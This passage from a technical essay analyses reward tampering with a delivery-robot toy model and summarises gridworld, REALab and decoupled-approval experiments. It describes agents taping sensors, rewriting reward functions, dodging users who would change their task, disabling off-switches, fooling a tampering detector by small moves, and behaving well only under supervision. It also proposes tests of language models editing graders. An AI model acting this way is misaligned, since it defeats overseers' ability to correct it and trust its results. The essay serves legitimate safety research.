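| Parcel frames, by today's reward function | 8 | 9 | at most 8 | Tapes |
| Parcel frames until the tape, then expected deliveries | 8 | at most 7.2 | at most 7.2 | Works |
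| Parcels in the learned model of the world | 8 | at most 7.2 | at most 7.2 | Works |
| The same, but the specification matched the frame | 8 | 9 | at most 8 | Tapes |

The 8 for rewriting in the second row assumes that the robot rewrites the function, tapes the lens in the next step and then collects eight parcel frames. Rewriting wastes a step, so the robot tapes the lens immediately instead. An agent that uses today's function and foresees its own later choices may expect less than 8 from rewriting, since its later self will receive 1 for doing nothing and may never tape the lens.

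The 7.2 comes from nine working steps at 0.8 each. This assumes the robot can still find doorsteps with the lens covered and keeps delivering after a rewrite. If not, these entries are lower, which strengthens the case for working.

Once a robot that adds up the reward signal has tampered, every later action earns 1, so it has no preference among them. Its customers may get anywhere from 0 to 7.2 parcels, depending on how it breaks ties. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that their proof for the hedonistic agent still works if the agent correctly predicts how the new utility function will change its behavior. So the robot can know that it will stop delivering and still assign that future a value of 9.

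*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference between the first row and the parcel-counting rows with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. A reinforcement learner would enter the machine, but an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not.

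In the last row, the robot's model of the world accurately predicts that no parcels will reach the doorsteps, but the designers' specification has picked out the wrong thing in the model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responds to worries about the learned model by pointing out that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair reply to worries about accuracy, but it doesn't address this row, where a better model would only make the robot better at taping.

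### How long the robot must plan ahead

For an agent that adds up the reward signal, with n steps left:

```
work:     0.8 · n
tamper:   n − 1
tamper if n − 1 > 0.8 · n,  so  n > 5
```

With five steps left, tampering and working are both worth 4. With six, tampering is worth 5 and working 4.8. If the robot delivers with probability p and tampering takes c steps, it tampers when the number of steps left, n, is greater than c / (1 − p). When tampering takes one step, a robot that delivers 95% of the time tampers with more than 20 steps left, and one that delivers 99% of the time tampers with more than 100. A more reliable robot therefore needs a longer plan before tampering is worth more than working, but for any p below 1 a long enough plan includes tampering.

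Discounting gives a similar threshold. If the robot plans over an infinite horizon with discount factor γ, working is worth 0.8 / (1 − γ) and tampering is worth γ / (1 − γ), so the robot tampers when γ is above 0.8.

Frequent maintenance can also deter tampering. If somebody removes the tape after every L frames, a robot that keeps replacing it averages L / (L + 1) per step, which exceeds 0.8 only when L is above 4, so daily inspections wouldn't deter a robot that takes thousands of frames a day.

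The robot may also doubt that the tape will work. Let q be the probability it assigns to success, and suppose that if the tape fails, the robot sees this at once and goes back to work. Taping is worth 9 · q + 7.2 · (1 − q), which exceeds 8 when q is above 4/9, or 44%. For n steps the threshold is 4 / (n − 1), so at 100 steps a 5% chance of success is enough. The delusion-box bound from Ring and Orseau would be 83% here, partly because under that bound a failed attempt earns nothing for the rest of the plan, whereas this robot loses only one step.

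### A robot that has to learn what counts

Now suppose that the robot isn't sure what its makers want. It gives probability c to "frames that show parcels" and 1 − c to "parcels on doorsteps", and it knows that a taped frame says nothing about a doorstep. Honest work is worth 8 under either hypothesis. Taping, if the robot goes on delivering afterwards, is worth

```
9 · c + 7.2 · (1 − c)  =  7.2 + 1.8 · c
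```

At c = 0.1 this is 7.38, so the robot works. When c is above 4/9, it tapes. Over 100 steps the threshold falls to about 4%, because taping takes only one delivery step and might bring the robot much more reward. Ordinary work never lowers c, because every untampered frame matches the actual doorstep. To prevent taping, the makers would have to give the robot other evidence, such as an instruction that separates the two cases, or a low enough prior for the frame hypothesis.

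So understanding the camera correctly isn't enough to keep a learner from tampering. The learner also has to be nearly certain that its makers don't care about pictures for their own sake, and the further ahead it plans, the more certain it has to be.

A learner that treats every reward as accurate does worse, because when it receives a reward of 1 while the doorstep is empty, it concludes that its makers want frames. It belongs in the table's first row with Everitt and Hutter's unrestricted agent, provided that some candidate utility function fits whatever reward it receives.

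The restriction forbids the robot from using the tape beside an empty doorstep, even if c is above 4/9, because its world model and its candidate utility functions disagree about the reward. The world model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while the utility functions give that reward a probability of only c. The proof covers a single action, so applying it to the ten-step robot is only an analogy.

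Dewey's value learner has less incentive to rewrite the reward function than the standard learner does. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the learner's updates are an abstract process rather than a physical one. The rule for P(U | h) fixes in advance which actions and observations may change the utility function, and rewriting the code on the chip does not change that rule. The robot would gain from a rewrite only if the designers' rule treated the rewritten function's output as evidence.

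### The user changes the task

The second test removes the tape and the rewrite. After step one, the user will come to the depot and install a reward function that rewards delivering letters instead of parcels. Letters are as easy to deliver as parcels. The robot can work during step one and be at the depot when the user arrives, or it can spend step one driving away, in which case the user never finds it. Driving away still counts as reward-function tampering.

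| Agent | Meets the user | Dodges | Choice | Delivers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the reward signal | 8 | 7.2 | Meets | Letters |
| Today's function, considering time inconsistency | 0.8 | 7.2 | Dodges | Parcels |
| Today's function, ignoring it | 8 | 7.2 | Meets | Letters |
| Fixed utility function for parcels | 8 | 7.2 | Meets | Parcels |
| Unknown utility function, parcels or letters equally likely after step one | 8 | 3.6 | Meets | What the user names |

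The considering robot predicts that after the visit it will deliver letters, which are worth nothing under its current reward function. Meeting the user is therefore worth only the 0.8 from step one, while dodging is worth nine steps of parcels. The ignoring robot plans as if it will deliver parcels for all ten steps, so dodging would only lose it a step. Once the new function is in place, however, it delivers letters.

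In the fixed-utility row, the robot has no reason to avoid the visit or to obey, because Dewey's equation contains no way for a user to replace U. It therefore carries on with parcels.

The result in the reward-signal row depends on letters being easy to deliver. If the robot delivers letters with probability p, meeting the user is worth 0.8 + 9 · p, so it avoids the user when p is below about 0.71. This means it accepts easy new tasks and avoids hard ones. The ignoring robot meets the user no matter how hard letters are to deliver.

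The learner in the last row knows that the user wants parcels in step one but not what the user wants after that. If it dodges, it has to guess and has an even chance of being right, so nine steps at 0.8 have an expected value of 3.6.

This learner will also give up a step to get instructions. Suppose that nobody is coming, that the user wants one of the two tasks for all ten steps, and that asking which one takes a step. Guessing is worth 8 · b, where b is the probability the learner assigns to the more likely task, and asking is worth 7.2, so the learner asks whenever b is below 0.9. The ignoring robot would never ask, because it values ten steps of today's task at 8 whatever the user wants.

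The learner may not obey the user even after meeting them. Suppose the learner is 95% sure that the user wants parcels and believes that any message from the user is right nine times in ten. If the user says "letters", the learner's odds in favor of parcels fall from 19:1 to 19:9. It is still 68% sure that the user wants parcels, so it goes on delivering them. A second, independent "letters" message brings the odds to 19:81, and the learner switches to letters.

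A counterfactual agent also meets the user if its safe policy is to wait at the depot. It can predict that the user would have switched the task to letters if it had waited, so it would deliver letters even after dodging the user, and dodging would only add a step. If the safe policy is to drive away, the predicted reward function still rewards parcels, and the agent meets the user but ignores the change.

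### Which models contain which

Several of these agents are special cases of others:

```
AIXI                         is one of the  agents that add up the reward signal
adding up the reward signal  is a case of   a utility function of the history
utility from beliefs         is a case of   a utility function of the history
a fixed utility function     is a case of   value learning
value learning               is a case of   a utility function of the history
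```

The third line holds because a belief state only summarizes the history. The converse fails if the summary leaves something out. For example, a function that rewards a parcel in the third frame has no belief-based equivalent once the robot's beliefs no longer record which frame was which. The inclusion also assumes a fixed rule for deriving beliefs from the history. If someone installs a new predictive model halfway through, the same history may lead to different beliefs.

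The last two lines together mean that value learners and fixed functions of the history describe the same agents, since a fixed U is a value learner that gives U probability 1 whatever happens. The difference is whether the designers write U directly or write candidate functions and a rule for weighing them.

The restricted agent in value reinforcement learning also belongs here. For the actions it is allowed to take, its value equals that of an agent whose known utility function is the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Everitt and Hutter considered building that simpler agent directly. It would never learn if the weights stayed fixed, but updating them at every step would make it maximize a different utility function each time. It would then be one of the agents that judge the future by their current utility function, and would share their problems with time inconsistency.

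Current-reward-function agents fit the list less neatly. They are fixed-utility agents while the function stays the same, but after an update they choose their next action to maximize a different sum. Everitt, Filan and colleagues observe that if the agent has only one utility function available, the self-modifying model becomes the standard one, and the hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents coincide.

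A robot with one fixed function, which counts parcels until the user's message and letters after it, behaves like the ignoring robot in the second test. It meets the user and then delivers letters. But if letters succeed only half the time, meeting the user is worth 0.8 + 4.5 = 5.3, so this robot dodges, while the ignoring robot still doesn't. By Dewey's construction, some function of the history matches the ignoring robot in every case, but writing it down requires knowing everything the ignoring robot would do.

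### Combining designs

The first test contains two separate choices, namely which version of the reward function scores later steps and what that function receives as input. Designers can combine them freely:

| | The function in force at each step | Today's function |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the frame | Tapes or rewrites (9) | Tapes (9) |
| Receives beliefs about parcels | Rewrites (9) | Works (8) |

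Using beliefs about parcels protects the robot's input but not its function, because a function that always returns 1 does so for any belief. Using today's function protects the function but not the input. Everitt and colleagues write out in full the agent in the bottom right corner, in the version that ignores time inconsistency, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions neither kind of tampering is an instrumental goal for it. For the robot, one of those assumptions is that the function reads the belief about the doorstep. If it reads the belief about the frame instead, the agent moves back up to the top right corner and tapes.

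Nearly all the designs use one of two techniques to keep a sensitive part of the system out of the agent's reach. The first evaluates the future with the present version of that part, such as the current reward function or the current predictive model. The second, used in direct learning, makes the goal depend on a hidden quantity that the agent can't influence. The first technique leads to time inconsistency, while hidden quantities are harder to specify and require more computation. History-based reward functions are the exception, but they can be combined with any of the protections for the reward function. Direct learning can also be combined with belief-based rewards, although the designers then have to restate the intended task in terms of the agent's beliefs.

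Designers can also have an agent consider some changes and ignore others, as with the vacuum that avoided magnets but accepted updates. A delivery robot that considered changes to its predictive model but ignored changes to its reward function would protect its map of the town from corruption and still let its user switch it to delivering letters.

If designers implement learning as a series of changes to the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn, much as Armstrong's naive agent avoided asking about cake and death. In the second test, disabling the receiver and driving away would each have a value of 7.2, compared with 0.8 otherwise.

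Everitt, Filan and colleagues give a similar warning about exploration. Suppose a rule makes the robot take a useless random action at every tenth step, in case it discovers something. Over 100 steps it expects 72 parcels, or 79.2 if it spends one step deleting the rule. A realistic robot that sees no value in the random actions deletes the rule, and may then never find out if its model of the town is wrong.

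### Agents that look alike

Without tape, rewriting or a visit from the user, all these robots, learners included, value ten steps of work at 8 and do nothing else. Their makers could watch them for years without finding out which design they had bought. Each added option separates some of the designs and leaves others together:

| Option available | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Rewriting only | Agents that add up the reward signal, and learners that take every reward as honest |
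| Tape only | The same agents, and those whose utility function, reward function or specification counts frames |
| Dodging the user only | The agent that uses today's function and considers time inconsistency |

A robot that passes the rewriting test may therefore still tape over its lens, and one that never tampers in the first test may drive away from its user in the second.

The robots' choices also depend on the length of the test. With four steps left, working is worth 3.2 and taping is worth 3, so even a robot that adds up the reward signal leaves the tape alone, though it will use the tape on a longer job. Dodging appears in shorter tests than taping does, because the considering robot compares 0.8 · (n − 1) with 0.8 and drives away whenever it has more than two steps left.

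These options don't distinguish between the two designs that worked in the first test, the history function that allows for tape and the function that counts parcels in the world model. Both value working at 8 and taping at 7.2 or less. They would differ if the robot found a trick that the history function's designers hadn't thought of, such as parking for nine steps in front of a shop window full of parcels. The history function allows only for tape, so it values that plan at 9. The other function values it at 0 because the world model predicts no deliveries.

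## Which model fits the learning algorithms in use

Each delivery robot came with a stated objective, but the code of a real learning algorithm contains an update rule instead, and someone has to work out which function, if any, the rule maximizes. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) look at the policy that the algorithm settles on after long training and the direction in which each update pushes the policy before then. The feedback alone isn't enough to predict either, since they found two versions of one algorithm that receive the same feedback and settle on different policies.

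### Four ways to train

As before, Θ_t is the reward function in force at step t, and k is the step at which the agent chooses.

| Training arrangement | What scores step t | Closest formal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning from a live signal | the number that arrives, computed by Θ_t | Standard learner |
| Planning against a frozen reward model | the frozen model | Fixed utility function of the history |
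| Planning against a reward model that keeps changing | today's version, Θ_k | Current-reward-function agent, ignoring time inconsistency |
| Learning from stored data | the number in the log | Standard learner, limited to what the log covers |

An online learner adds up the rewards it receives, whichever version of the reward function produced them. Online learners resemble AIXI least early in training, because many of them explore only by taking occasional random actions instead of planning experiments. These learners discover that jamming a sensor increases their reward only after they have jammed it.

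A reward model is a network that engineers train to predict a reward signal or people's ratings. If they freeze it and a planner uses it to score imagined futures, the planner is one of Dewey's agents with a learned U, so it has no reason to alter the model but may still corrupt the model's input. The planner also searches for the highest-scoring futures, including ones the model scores wrongly.

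This match requires the planner to call the reward model directly. Engineers often use a frozen model to compute rewards while a policy learns by trial and error, as is common when fine-tuning language models on human ratings. The learner then receives the model's output as a number, and an action that changed the number before it arrived would earn reward like any other. Such a system is a standard learner, even though its reward model never changes.

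If people keep retraining the reward model, a planner that uses the current version without predicting the retraining behaves like the ignoring agent. The match is good when the training data come from people who observe the world, but it fails when the data are the reward signal itself, because retraining then shifts the planner's goal toward whatever produces the signal. How quickly the goal shifts depends on what the reward model learned first.

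Suppose the vacuum's reward model is x · (dust removed) + y · (sensor reading), and early training left x = 1 and y = 0. In the hall both quantities are 0.6, so the model predicts a reward of 0.6, which is what the vacuum receives. Because there is no error to correct, y stays at 0 however long the vacuum cleans, and a plan to jam the sensor scores 0. Then fluff lands on the sensor and pushes its reading to 1, so the reward is 1 although no dust has been removed. An update that corrects half the error raises y to 0.5. If training continues on a mix of such accidents and ordinary steps, the only weights that fit all the data are x = 0 and y = 1. Jamming the sensor then scores 1, compared with 0.6 for cleaning the hall.

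At any moment this planner maximizes a fixed function, but retraining updates that function to follow the reward signal. Like Hibbard's agent, the planner has only one model, so it never jams the sensor to see what happens.

It is least clear which model fits agents that learn from stored data. Everitt and colleagues model agents that learn while deployed. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to agents that gather data and learn in separate phases, but leave the details to later work. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out that an agent that learns only from earlier data may have few or no chances to tamper. They also expect real deployments to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which would give the agent chances to tamper again.

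What such an agent learns depends on its log. Suppose 50 of 10,000 logged steps have fluff on the sensor and a recorded reward of 1. A learner that trusts the log concludes that fluff gives more reward than the hall. If engineers delete those 50 steps, the learner has no evidence about fluff's reward. Engineers could also recompute every logged reward with the current reward function. This removes any reward gained from a forged update, which brings the learner closer to a current-reward-function agent. The fluff steps would still get a reward of 1, because the current function also gives 1 to the false reading.

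### When someone overrides the agent

Two learners can receive the same live signal and still react differently to people who interfere with them. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate toward a target, and the targets differ in how they value the next state:

```
Q-learning:       r + γ · (the highest Q in the next state)
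Virtual Sarsa:    r + γ · (the Q of an action drawn from the agent's own policy)
Empirical Sarsa:  r + γ · (the Q of the action that really happens next)
```

Here r is the reward received and γ is the discount factor. If nobody overrides the agent, the two forms of Sarsa are the same algorithm. The distinction comes from Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They report that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa ignore interruptions, but ordinary Sarsa does not.

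*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this. An agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One tile in the corridor stops the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button on a longer route turns the interruptions off.

Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps and the route past the button takes 10. The button route is worth 50 − 10 = 40. The direct route is worth 44 if nothing stops the agent and −100 if something does, which averages to −28 if the two outcomes are equally likely. Empirical Sarsa learns the average of −28 and presses the button, while Q-learning learns 44 and takes the direct route.

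Q-learning scores 44 because the program records the action executed during an interruption. Suppose the agent proposes "left" on the interruption tile, and the mechanism substitutes "up", which leads into a wall. The program records "up", so the estimate for "left" changes only when the agent actually goes left, and it then reaches the goal. The learning target for the previous step uses the highest estimate on the tile, which is still the one for "left". Leike and colleagues had to change their code slightly to record the executed action. If the program had recorded "left", half the attempts to go left would have seemed to fail.

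"AI Safety Gridworlds" reports tests of two deep reinforcement learning agents, each trained for a million steps with 20 random seeds, with the worst quarter of the runs dropped. In one environment, the agent can press a button that disables its off-switch. A2C, which learns only from its own current behavior, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. In another environment, the agent waters tomatoes and receives reward for each one that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket.

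Rainbow's two results show where it stops behaving like the ignoring agent. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore time inconsistency and that some variants of Sarsa may take it into account. But Q-learning ignores changes to its *actions* and still adds up the reward signal. If it can observe that a forged update raises its later rewards, it will learn to assign the forgery a higher value. To turn it into an ignoring current-reward-function agent, engineers would also have to score its experience with the current reward function.

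The same indifference can hurt the agent. In a third environment, a flask of whisky gives a reward of 5 but makes the agent act at random 90% of the time, so it struggles to reach a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated future reward as if it would walk straight to the coin afterwards. With a Sarsa update instead of Q-learning, it learned to avoid the flask.

The difference depends on whether an algorithm's target uses the actions that really happen. Leike and colleagues had explained it by whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy, like Sarsa) or about the best policy (off-policy, like Q-learning). But Langlois and Everitt proved that Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy, converges to the same answer as Q-learning, the policy that would be best if nobody overrode the agent. The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state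 infinitely often, which is impossible if a supervisor always blocks one of them.

They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps the changes that raise total reward. In their test world, an agent first chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and with probability 10% gets the other. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the task earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the policies below, and the last column follows from the rules of the test world.

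| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

A policy that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa do much worse because they choose actions as if there were no supervisor. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the later intervention but doesn't change the behavior in simulation that triggers it. The evolution strategy behaves well only where the supervisor is watching. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the most preferable, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

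The supervisor in this world reads the policy itself, as Orseau and Ring's environments read an agent's code. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's internals affect the world only through its actions. That assumption fails here, and the evolution strategy is the algorithm that exploits the failure.

On versions of the off-switch and whisky worlds, none of the four algorithms both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Designers can get both desired behaviors if they decide, for each kind of interference, whether the learner should treat it as an override or as part of the world. If the program records the action that the drunk agent *proposed*, Q-learning learns to avoid whisky because its proposed actions often fail after drinking.

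### Feedback made of movable blocks

The tomato bucket was a tile that the designers added for tampering. REALab, a platform that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind, instead stores all feedback in ordinary objects inside a simulated 3D room. The distance between two blocks along one axis represents a number. The agent corrupts the next reading by pushing one block and every later reading by pushing the other.

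In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues trained a standard learner on the reward it read from the blocks. The learner ignored the apples and moved the blocks. The researchers then looked for a learner that would leave the blocks alone.

The proposal starts from approval, a supervisor's score for an action that already takes the action's later consequences into account. The agent only has to maximize the next score, which makes it a reinforcement learner with a horizon of one step. Such an agent has no reason to walk across the room to reach a block, but it will move a block that is within reach. The proposal also adds decoupling, which draws two actions independently from the policy at each step. The agent carries out one and receives the score for the other.

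Suppose the policy cleans half the time and pushes a block the other half. Cleaning gets an approval of 1 and pushing gets 0, but pushing adds 10 to the next score.

| Average score credited to | Clean | Push the block |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 1 + ½ · 10 = 6 | 0 + ½ · 10 = 5 |

Pushing still corrupts the scores, but it now raises both averages equally, so cleaning stays ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the method works whenever the corruption adds the same amount to every score, but they consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. If a push adds 10 only to scores about pushing, pushing averages 5 and cleaning 1, so the method fails. But if the policy pushes only 5% of the time, pushing averages 0.5 and cleaning stays ahead. A policy that rarely tampers to begin with may therefore be safe even when the assumption fails.

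They counted an episode as tampering if the number read from the blocks ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The main results for the apple task are:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learner with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
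| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learner with a secure reward signal | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is a baseline for the others, because an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. The standard learner had three training runs, and its tampering rate varied by about 20% across them. The other results are averages over only two runs. The approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task with a secure reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could supply scores of that quality.

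The Q-learning version needs a correction because it queries some actions more often than others. Without the correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19%, and in theory the algorithm can converge on tampering. The feedback function is the same in both cases, so it alone doesn't determine the objective.

The detector failed in the way that Dewey's designers have to worry about. It was a network trained on labelled examples to recognize tampering, and it penalized the agent and ended the episode when it was confident enough. It caught all the tampering by a standard learner that it hadn't seen before. But the learner that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode.

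These experiments distinguish agents that pursue the reward number they receive from agents whose learning removes the gain from changing it, but they can't distinguish all the formal models. Kumar and colleagues argue that rewriting a reward function is equivalent to corrupting its output at every step if the received feedback is identical. That is true for a learner that sees only the feedback. But it means that moving a block represents both kinds of tampering, so the platform can't show whether an agent would tape over a lens and leave the reward function alone.

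### Does a trained policy seek reward?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay, which came up in connection with Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, objects to describing trained policies as reward-seekers at all. The simplest policy-gradient update shows why:

```
θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)
```

θ stands for the parameters of the policy π, and α for the step size. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and r sets how far the parameters move. Reward appears in the update and not in the policy, which goes on acting if training stops and no more reward arrives.

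In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever computations led to the tidying, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the AI later works out that the button produces reward, Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, because it has no history of reinforcement for thoughts about the button. The AI can also foresee that pressing the button would change its future behavior. This resembles the reasoning of a considering current-reward-function agent, although nobody designed the AI to plan that way.

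I think the objection is right about the update rule, but the replies limit what follows from it. If the AI presses the button during training, by accident or by experiment, the same update makes pressing more likely. REALab's standard learner had no built-in concept of reward but still learned to carry blocks around, because moving a block produced far more observed reward than an apple did. In that setting, Turner's account and the standard-learner model predict the same behavior, provided that the agent moves blocks during training.

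The evolution strategy's policy is a still clearer case. It exploited the flaw in reality and hid this in simulation, as a calculating reward-maximizer would, although it may have been only a set of action probabilities that the search had selected. A policy can therefore do what a formal model predicts without representing reward. An algorithm that does represent reward can also depart from the model's prediction, as Q-learning did when it kept choosing the option that the supervisor punished. Langlois and Everitt stress that many reinforcement learning algorithms systematically depart from reward maximization when someone changes their actions.

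Another reply concerns systems that plan. In the retrained reward model above, the planner pursued the model's current prediction and never the signal itself, which fits Turner's view. But after enough accidents with fluff, its goal had become the sensor reading. Whether that happens depends on which explanation of reward the system learns first and whether later experience contradicts it. Cohen's reply about unfamiliar video games applies when an agent must keep using its score to work out what to do.

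The predictions that still hold are about the best policy for a given objective. They apply directly to a system that searches for plans with an explicit objective, but they apply to a trained policy only to the extent that training approaches the optimum and visits the situations in question. Everitt and colleagues similarly limit their claims to the objective that training sets, excluding any goals that a learned model might have of its own.

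The gridworld and REALab agents were small networks or tables trained from scratch in one simulated world. A language model begins reinforcement learning after training on human text, so it may know what a grader is before it receives any reward. It doesn't have to discover tampering through random movement, which weakens one reason to expect a trained policy to miss it.

Counting how often a language model changes its own grade is not enough to tell the formal models apart. Suppose a language model writes programs and a grader scores them. An experimenter could let it edit the grader's code in one condition and the test results the grader reads in another. An agent that maximizes the sum of its reward signal would tamper in both conditions, while one that applies its current reward function to the function's input would edit only the test results. A habit learned in training could produce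 either pattern, so the experiment would need opportunities to tamper that differ from any the language model had encountered before.

The experimenter could also vary how many graded tasks remain. For the delivery robot, tampering took one step and increased total reward only when more than five steps were left. A model that plans for reward should switch between tampering and not tampering at the corresponding point, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a model with a learned habit of editing graders.
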